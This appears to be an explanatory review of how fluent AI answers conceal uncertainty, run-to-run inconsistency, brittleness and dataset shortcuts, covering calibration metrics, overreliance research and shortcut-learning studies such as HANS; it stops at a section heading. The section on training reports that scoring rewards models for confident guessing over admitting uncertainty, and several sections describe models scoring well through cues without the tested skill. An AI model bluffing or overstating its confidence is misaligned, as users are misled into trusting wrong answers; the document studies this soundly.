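# How fluent AI outputs conceal uncertainty, brittleness and dataset shortcuts from users

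## What users see of an AI answer, and what they do not

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent, meaning well formed and easy to read, but a false answer can be just as fluent as a true one. Computer scientists study how often models are wrong, unstable or right for the wrong reason, while psychologists study how well people can judge an answer from its text alone.

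Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that blocks KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, under identical instructions, sometimes named the drug's target as KRAS G12C and sometimes as KRAS G12D, a different mutation. The two answers differ by one letter, and a reader cannot tell from that letter which is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call such an error a confabulation, which they define as a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that whether it appears depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the program's random choices).

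Their experiments used models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, but newer models still contradict themselves. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten responses to each of 270 questions. When Claude 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe, one response stated that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, while another stated emphatically that it guarantees only encryption. Both scored 9 or above for quality. Claude 4.7 was consistent on 249 of the 270 questions and GPT 5.5 on 262, but a user who asks once sees only one answer and cannot tell whether another run would contradict it.

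### How a model writes an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and the text produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the sampler then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the answer is complete.

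Suppose the text so far is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12", and the model gives the token "C" a probability of 65% and "D" a probability of 30% (these numbers are invented). Three runs in ten will then produce the wrong mutation. Every later token builds on that "D", so the answer may go on to explain fluently how the drug acts on G12D. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes the same effect in general terms, explaining that one word with a different meaning partway through can change which words follow and lead to a different answer.

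An ordinary chat window shows the tokens in an answer without their probabilities, so a token with a probability below 70% looks the same as one at 99%. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool that colours each token according to how likely it was. Berry gave two older models the same question about an essay by Italo Calvino. At the 26th token, the one Gemini 2.0 Flash produced had a probability of only 11.76%, and the one GPT-4o produced had a probability of 49.27%. Across the two responses, 174 tokens had a probability below 70%.

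Many of those 174 places are probably harmless. Farquhar and colleagues explain that token probabilities also reflect a choice between phrasings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. If a chatbot displayed every probability, users would struggle to tell uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording.

Software developers can sometimes see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters are public) on their own machine can read all of them. For commercial models, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some companies return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens and others return none. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they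 have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so developers using those two models cannot see the probabilities any more than users can.

### Internal, stated and user confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer, how certain the text sounds, or how sure the reader is that the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the first and third separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

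Internal confidence is the probability the model computes for its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short open answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

User confidence is how probable a user thinks it is that the model's answer is right. Users normally cannot see the model's internal confidence, and their estimates tend to be too high. Steyvers and colleagues give an invented example in which the model assigns its answer a probability of 46% and a user who reads its explanation assigns it 95%.

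Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in words ("I am fairly sure") or as a percentage. The model generates this statement token by token, like the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence need not match the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

Internal confidence is also an imperfect gauge of reliability, especially for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer token depends on that reasoning, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes explicit. If the reasoning concludes in favour of B, then B is a very likely next token, even if the reasoning is poor.

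### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers held at 80%, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

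Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, conf is the bin's average confidence, and acc is its share of correct answers. A score of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The formula counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

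$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac12\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are their confidences, and $I$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print lacks the term for ties, which matters when a model states only a few round percentages.

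Take ten answers. The model states 90% for five of them and 60% for the other five, and three are right in each group. The 90% group has an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 0.3. The 60% group has no gap at all. So

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.9-0.6|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6-0.6|=0.15$$

To compute the AUC, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs (three right at 90%, two wrong at 60%) and the lower confidence in another six. The remaining twelve are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is $(6+12/2)/24=0.5$. (Counting ties as zero would give 0.25, which misleadingly looks worse than chance.) A user who checked only the five answers at 60% would therefore catch no more errors than one who checked five at random, even though an ECE of 0.15 looks tolerable and the two percentages look informative.

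A model can score perfectly on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, ECE would be a perfect 0, but AUC would still be 0.5. If it had stated 99% for the six right answers and 91% for the four wrong ones, AUC would be a perfect 1, but ECE would be about 0.36.

Stated and internal confidence can also score very differently for the same model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% right. Its ECE was 0.085 on internal confidence and 0.625 on stated confidence. All five of the paper's main models had a worse ECE on stated confidence in this exam, although neither signal was reliably better on easier tests. The paper also found that changing how the token probabilities were normalised moved ECE by 0.149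 on average, as much as the entire ECE in the example above. This makes ECE figures from different papers hard to compare.

### Uncertainty, brittleness and shortcuts

A model is uncertain about an answer when it divides its probability among answers with different meanings. Users can look for this uncertainty by asking the same question several times. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false. The 2025 version, GPT-5 mini, was right all ten times on 72.9% of them. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release on the study, Cicek mentions several cases in which ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

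The model's answers changed from run to run on only about 13% of the hypotheses. On another 13.9%, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Cicek and colleagues overstate the inconsistency by treating all of the remaining 27% as a failure of consistency. Asking again would have exposed the changing answers but not the stable errors.

The mix of stable and unstable errors differs considerably between models. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested models on 45 medical cases, running each case ten times. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo was always wrong on 22 cases and inconsistent on 5, meaning that its advice depended on the run. A later reasoning model, o4-mini-high, was always wrong on only 4 but inconsistent on 20. GPT-4.5-preview did not vary at all. Some of the newest models are steadier on some tasks. In *Language models can notice an impossible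 engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in every one of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time.

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change to the input that should not matter. Repeating a question word for word will not reveal it. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction away from the text it applied to. On two tests of sorting short texts, this lowered the accuracy of all five main models by between 6 and 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B sorted 75% of news items correctly with the instruction next to the question and 28% with it moved. On two reasoning tests, the same move made little difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a single sentence, separated from its instruction, as text to continue instead of text to classify, but they did not test this. Their models are small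 enough to run on a single graphics card, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about large commercial systems. Some apparent brittleness also comes from faulty scoring. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on a science test, measured accuracy fell from 70–90% to 10–20%, mostly because their program looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

Larger models can be sensitive to layout too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which of two moral violations was worse, with the models' reasoning modes off. Swapping the order of the two options changed the resulting ranking of moral principles, or whether the answers formed a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Because a moral ranking has no answer key, this instability can't be measured as a loss of accuracy. Averaging over all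 the runs hid the instability, making four of the five models appear to have a stable ranking, and nearly the same one.

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a dataset by relying on a cue instead of the skill the dataset is meant to test. In a test by Cicek and colleagues, GPT-5 mini correctly judged 80% of hypotheses overall, but only 16.4% of those that research had not supported. These figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. The paper's correction for guessing, which reduces 80% to 60%, misses this because it assumes that a guesser is right half the time. These results don't show that the model followed such a rule, but an 80% score is not enough to rule it out.

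Shortcuts are the hardest of these faults for users to see, because a model that relies on a cue in the data instead of the intended skill can still give stable, confident answers that are right on ordinary cases. Exposing a shortcut requires cases where the cue and the skill lead to different answers. Many datasets contain such cues unintentionally, and a user who asks one question cannot tell whether the answer relied on one.

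### Overreliance and trust

Whether this does harm depends on what the user does next. Overreliance means accepting an AI output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats it as a behaviour and gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects good things of them. The two often go together, but a programmer with a deadline in an hour may distrust the code and use it anyway.

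Underreliance is the opposite error, in which a user rejects a correct output and keeps their own worse answer. Ibrahim and colleagues say its causes include users overestimating their own ability and distrusting the machine because of its earlier mistakes. Overreliance and underreliance both describe how a decision turned out, so a user can overrely on an answer they had good reason to accept.

Researchers cannot tell whether people rely on an AI from agreement alone. Someone who already believed that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C would agree with a chatbot's answer to that effect without relying on it. To measure reliance, some experimenters record people's own answers first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch.

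## Four accounts of why users misjudge AI answers

Researchers disagree about why people accept wrong answers from an AI. Some think readers take smooth prose as a sign of truth. Others blame training that rewards models for guessing, or tests that make models look more skilled than they are. Still others think the problem is overstated, because people often discount AI advice and because relying on an accurate system makes sense.

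### The reader: ease as a sign of truth

According to *Judging Truth*, a psychological review, people judge the truth of a claim in three ways. They lean towards acceptance, since most claims they meet are true. They may compare the claim with what they remember. They also treat feelings as evidence, including how easily they take the claim in. This ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, is the reader's experience, but well-formed text tends to produce it.

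People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer, so they can't rely much on memory to judge the reply. Instead they rely on a general tendency to accept claims and on how easy the text feels to read. Since a language model writes easy text whether or not its claims are true, readers will overrate its false answers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) add in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that, without better evidence, people also take a speaker's certainty as a sign of competence.

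These habits can be reasonable. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to examine whether ease justifies belief. In terms of odds, the theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose that 80% of the claims a person meets are true, and that 90% of the true ones but only 60% of the false ones are easy to read (all invented numbers). True claims are then 1.5 times as likely to be easy to read, which raises the odds that an easy claim is true from 4:1 to 6:1, or 86%. Now suppose that a chatbot is also right 80% of the time but writes every answer equally smoothly. Ease of reading is no longer evidence of truth, so the chance that an answer is right stays at 80%. A reader who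 still treats ease as a sign of truth will put the chance at 86%, which is six points too high, although most of that trust is justified.

*Illusory implications* contrasts the theory that ease makes a claim persuasive with psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people believe any idea when they first entertain it and must "unbelieve" it afterwards. If Gilbert is right, a clumsy false answer should at first persuade users about as well as a smooth one.

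*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) adds users' motives to the explanation. Users often ask leading questions and stop when they get a coherent answer that they like. The paper calls the resulting certainty "artificial confidence" because it comes from the form of the exchange and not from evidence. This account implies that users will be worst at judging answers that agree with them.

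A polished answer can also appear to be backed by evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the invented example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline without showing the notice. The paper calls such wording a verification signifier. It suggests that the claim can be checked but doesn't give the user a way to check it, as a link to the notice would.

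### Epistemia

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. They compared how models and people evaluate news outlets, and worried that a model could match expert ratings by relying on word associations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expanded the idea into a broader theory of what happens when people get their answers from language models.

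They begin with the change from search engines to chatbots. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. It produces that answer by sampling likely continuations and, they argue, has no internal step for testing claims against the world. Seeing a finished answer, the user skips the evaluation too, which results in "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

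Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences between human and machine judgment, which they call fault lines: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own uncertainty, matters most for misjudged answers. They hold that language models lack it entirely, and that a model's "I'm not sure" does not reflect its internal state.

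They also distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. Automation bias presupposes a source that could deserve trust, and they deny that a language model is one. On their account, epistemia therefore persists even when the answers are accurate.

That last claim makes epistemia broader than misjudging answers, because it also covers users who accept a true answer without evaluating it. Evidence that people skip evaluation would therefore support the theory without showing that they end up with false beliefs.

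*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) puts less of the blame on individual readers. It uses the term "eikotic closure" for the step at which a plausible continuation comes across as a final result, and uncertainty and disagreement are no longer visible. According to the paper, design produces this step and wider cultural habits encourage it. If so, teaching users to be careful will not be enough to prevent it.

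### The training: rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) focus on the model rather than the reader. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that a model cannot reliably answer questions about facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely in its training text, such as the birthday of a person who is not famous. Developers compare models mostly on benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

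Kalai and colleagues compare two models that know the same things. Model A says when it is uncertain and never makes anything up, while Model B guesses whenever it is uncertain. Model B scores higher, so developers who go by the score will prefer it. Kalai and colleagues liken this to students bluffing in an exam. People learn outside school that bluffing can backfire, but developers keep optimising models for exam-style tests, so users get guesses that they mistake for knowledge.

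This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but only partly explains why it sounds certain. A grader that checks only the date gives "It was probably 30 September" the same score as "It was 30 September". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out such hedges.

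Human ratings may explain the tone of AI answers. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* argues that the people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer agreeable, fluent and confident ones, so training reinforces those qualities. Benchmark scoring is a separate pressure, and changing either would leave the other in place. A model could learn to abstain more often and still sound too sure when it does answer.

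### The test: scores that overstate skill

Even a perfectly calm and sceptical user needs some idea of how good a system is, and benchmark scores are a common source. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how those scores can mislead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Datasets contain cues that go along with the right answer without being the thing that the test is about. Photographs of cows, for instance, usually show grass.
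2. Training favours any rule that gets the right answers on the training data, whether it uses the cue or the intended skill.
3. Developers commonly split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so the same cues appear in both.
4. A high test score is therefore compatible with either rule.

The conclusion holds even for a model that learned the intended skill, because a developer who has only the ordinary test score cannot know whether it did. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting more data does not by itself remove the cues, since a very large dataset can have the same systematic biases as a small one.

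Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, apply the argument to current models that take both images and text. They write that developers and researchers have assumed that a higher score on questions about images means a better understanding of images. That inference fails if a model can get the answers from the wording of the questions. They extend the point to the reasoning that many models now display. If a model can describe an X-ray it was never given as convincingly as one it was given, a convincing description is not evidence that the model looked at an X-ray.

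The test account is weakest at explaining how benchmark scores affect users' judgments. Many people have never looked up a score for the chatbot they use. Scores can still influence them indirectly, through advertising, news reports, or a hospital's decision to buy one system over another. But the account explains much less when someone judges a chatbot by a few months of their own use.

### The dissent: reliance is often reasonable

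The dissent combines arguments from several fields. One concerns how much people trust an AI to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues, who also warn about overreliance, note that underreliance, or "algorithm aversion", can go as far as avoiding a system altogether. If people start out trusting an AI too little, fluent prose may bring their trust closer to the right level.

Another argument is that users who accept wrong answers may be acting sensibly. Suppose that a user working alone would get 60 of 100 questions right, that the AI gets 95 right, and that the user cannot tell which five are wrong. Without further checking, the user does best by accepting every answer. But an experimenter who looked only at the five wrong answers would record 100% overreliance, because the user accepted all five. This measure omits how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the user is to be right alone, and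 what is at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues cite models of reliance that include all three.

*Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) summarises work by Ferrario, Facchini and Termine on whether high accuracy is enough to make an AI an epistemic authority, meaning a source people trust because its judgment is more competent than their own. It also discusses Hauswald, who argues that an AI can play a similar role. On this view, users need reliable indicators that the system gets correct results in the relevant field, but they don't need to treat its output as a person's testimony.

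The dissent is most open to challenge on those indicators. Benchmark scores are an obvious candidate, but there are reasons to doubt them in the test account. A user's own experience is another, but its reliability depends on how well the user notices errors, because a user who never discovers that an answer was wrong will count it as a success.

The dissenters' remaining argument is that experimenters, who have to supply errors to study how people respond to them, usually supply far more in laboratory studies than a good system would make. Suppose that participants accept 60% of the wrong answers they see. If half the answers in the experiment are wrong, 30% of all answers are accepted errors. If 5% are wrong in ordinary use, and people accept the same share of them, the figure is 3%. But people may catch a smaller share when errors are rare, because a long run of good answers gives them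 little reason to check, and the figure would then be above 3%.

Laboratory tasks also remove options that users have in ordinary conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that users may ask for evidence, dispute a response or move on. People who are shown one fixed answer and forbidden to look anything up will miss errors that they would have caught at home. How much this matters depends on how often people use those options. The reader account gives a reason to expect that they often won't, because an answer that feels right does not seem to need checking.

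### Where the accounts fit together and where they conflict

The reader and training accounts are complementary, since training explains why false answers sound sure and the psychology of fluency explains why people believe them. The training and test accounts are also compatible, although they concern different faults in benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues object to scoring that rewards guessing, while Geirhos, Asadi and their colleagues object to questions that a model can answer with a shortcut. If benchmarks deducted points for wrong answers, a model could still score well with shortcuts, and removing every shortcut would not fix the scoring that rewards guesses.

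The theory of epistemia and the training account disagree about whether hallucinations are avoidable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard them as structurally unavoidable, because a model must always produce an output. Kalai and colleagues regard them as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluations, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The premise that a model must produce an output does not settle the disagreement, because "I don't know" is also an output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that such a sentence does not reflect anything inside the model, but that is a further claim, which experimenters can test by measuring whether the model's internal confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

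We also can't tell from token-by-token sampling whether a model's probabilities carry a good deal of information about truth or none. Kalai and colleagues remark in their 2025 paper that, statistically, producing one word at a time means no more for a model than it does for a human speaker.

The accounts predict different outcomes when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Most of the predictions below follow from the accounts' premises but do not appear in the papers.

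| Only this changes | Reader | Training | Test | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish of the answer | Trust rises with polish | No change, unless polish sounds like certainty | No prediction | Little change if users have better evidence |
| Label, "AI" or "human" | Polish raises trust under either label | No prediction | No prediction | Trust is lower under "AI" |
| Stated confidence | Trust rises with it | Trust rises with it, earned or not | No prediction | Trust follows it as far as it has proved accurate |
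| Cue in the test | No prediction | No prediction | Removing the cue lowers the score but not the skill | Little change in reliance, because users go by results on their own tasks |

If the label "AI" lowers trust, that would support the dissent without refuting the reader account. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* distinguishes cues about who made a statement from cues in the experience of reading it, and both can affect the same judgment. The label could also lower trust and still leave it too high for the system's accuracy. To find out whether users trust AI too much, researchers therefore have to compare that trust with the system's accuracy rather than with trust in people.

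Several questions decide between the accounts:

- Do current models keep their scores when a test no longer contains the cue, or when they do not get the image that a question is about? If they do, the test account mostly describes the past.
- Does a model's internal confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, and does its stated confidence follow? A model that has the information but does not express it fits the training account. A model without the information fits the theory of epistemia.
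- Does polish raise trust when the content is identical?
- Can users tell right answers from wrong ones, and do they adjust when they find out that the AI was wrong? *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) investigates the second part by giving participants feedback from outside the conversation. The dissent needs users to adjust, and to get enough feedback in ordinary life to do so.
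- How accurate is the AI compared with the person using it, and what would checking cost?

One disagreement would remain even if researchers answered all of these questions. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and people accept its answers without thinking. The dissenters would call this a success if the remaining errors did little harm. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still see harm, because they value the practice of judgment as well as its results. More data on error rates cannot resolve that difference, but evidence on whether people lose the ability to judge for themselves would be relevant to how much the practice is worth.

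## How datasets teach shortcuts that pass as skill

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tensed up as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed.

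Von Osten unknowingly gave the horse the signal at every show, so more shows would only have added to the apparent evidence that it could do arithmetic. Test scores can mislead developers in the same way if the questions in a dataset contain hints to the answers.

### Why a learner picks up a cue

Many early studies of shortcuts used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the right label is "neutral".

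An invented dataset has 900 sentence pairs, with 300 in each of three classes. The word "not" appears in 50% of the contradictions and 10% of the other pairs. A rule that ignores meaning could answer "contradiction" if the pair contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise.

| Class | Pairs with "not" | Pairs without "not" | Right answers from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 150 | 150 | 150 |
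| Entailment | 30 | 270 | 270 |
| Neutral | 30 | 270 | 0 |

The rule gets 420 of the 900 pairs right, or 46.7%, while guessing would get 33.3%.

A neural network can learn this rule without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time to make the correct labels more probable. Of the 210 pairs with "not", 150 are contradictions, so raising the probability of "contradiction" whenever "not" appears immediately reduces the error. Learning to compare the two meanings would eventually score higher, but it takes many adjustments that work together. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common training objective tends to make networks stop learning once they find a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions.

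If the developer holds back a random third of the pairs for testing, "not" is about as common in each class as in the full set, so the rule scores about 46.7% there too. Held-out tests are good for detecting when a network has memorised its training examples, because it does worse on new ones, but they don't detect the "not" rule, which works equally well on both.

The rule stops working once "not" is equally common in every class. If a share $p$ of each class contains the word, the rule gets $300p$ contradictions and $300(1-p)$ entailments right. These add up to 300 for any $p$, so the score falls to 33.3%.

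Checking calibration on the held-out pairs would not expose the rule either. A network that had learned only how often each label goes with "not" would give "contradiction" a probability of 71% whenever the word appeared, and would be right 71% of the time. On the balanced pairs it would still give 71% but be right only 33% of the time.

Held-out scores can even be higher for the worse of two models. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94.0% right on held-out posts. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. They trained a second classifier on a version of the data without many of these cues, and it got 88.6% right on the held-out posts. They then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.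 The original got 57.3% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the second got 69.0%.

### Defining a shortcut by where it fails

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that works on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, meaning data collected and sampled in the same way. It fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on all three.

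Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. When they varied the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned position. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a network uses a cue therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

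This definition is testable, but the result depends on which tests researchers run. A rule that relies on a cue will pass if the cue also holds in the new data, as happened with some of the chest X-ray cues described below.

### Sentence pairs that give away the answer

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. This is a blind test, which withholds an input the model should need. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, the classifier got 67.0% right without seeing any premises, while always naming the most common class would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for always naming the most common class. Researchers now run similar tests on models that answer questions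 about images.

The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each class, and they seem to have fallen into habits that saved effort. To contradict a premise, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. For an entailed hypothesis, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Even the most predictive words were not very frequent, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

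Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into "easy" ones, which the blind classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models, all of which were given the premises, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap supports this, but the blind classifier got every hard question wrong by definition, so a model that scored 72.7% on them was using more than that classifier's cues.

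Other datasets had the same problem. Poliak and colleagues tested models that saw only the hypothesis on ten inference datasets, and on six of them the models beat the score from always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset on which hypothesis-only models did poorly. But in its second and third rounds, RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time, did little better with the premises than without them. A low hypothesis-only score is therefore not enough to show that models given the full input succeed through skill.

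A blind test shows that a dataset contains a usable cue, but a model that gets the full input may not depend on it. To find out what such models were doing, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed three rules that they might have learned and built a test, HANS, on which those rules fail half the time:

| Rule | Example on which it fails |
|---|---|
| A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
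| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| A premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, all four almost always answered "entailment". That answer was correct where the rules held, but where they failed the models mostly scored below 10%, with chance at 50%. BERT got 0% right on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A model guessing at random would get about half of the questions right, so one that gets nearly all of them wrong is probably following a rule.

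The training data rarely penalized models for relying on the shared-words rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, about negation, and keeping the first. BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better, since it did well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects.

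People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, and did about equally well whether the rules held (75%) or failed (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. Its score on the ordinary MultiNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test could barely distinguish a model that failed HANS from one that passed it. The fix was also incomplete. When they left out examples where a passive sentence entailed the hypothesis, but kept those where it did not, BERT got 0% right on the omitted kind. It may have learned that passive premises never entail anything.

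*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports an even larger drop in performance. In the task, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average of untrained people.

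With the claim and the reason removed, BERT still reached 71% using the warrants alone. Niven and Kao found that the strongest single cue was "not". When only one of the two warrants contained it, that warrant was right 61% of the time across the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test set. "Not" alone would have raised a test score to only about 51.5%, so most of the 71% must have come from other cues. BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore the word.

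Niven and Kao cancelled out all cues in the warrants by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated. For example, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes the right one. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, still trained on the original questions, averaged 50% on the new test, and its best run reached 53%.

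Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair reading of these results, but the training set had only 1,210 examples, which may have been too few to teach the skill. Their attempt to explain BERT's full 77% score from the blind tests is less convincing. They took the best run with the warrants alone and added the gains from the best runs that also included the reason or the claim, but on average including either lowered BERT's score. The mirrored test is better evidence because it does not depend on this sum.

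### X-rays that reveal the hospital

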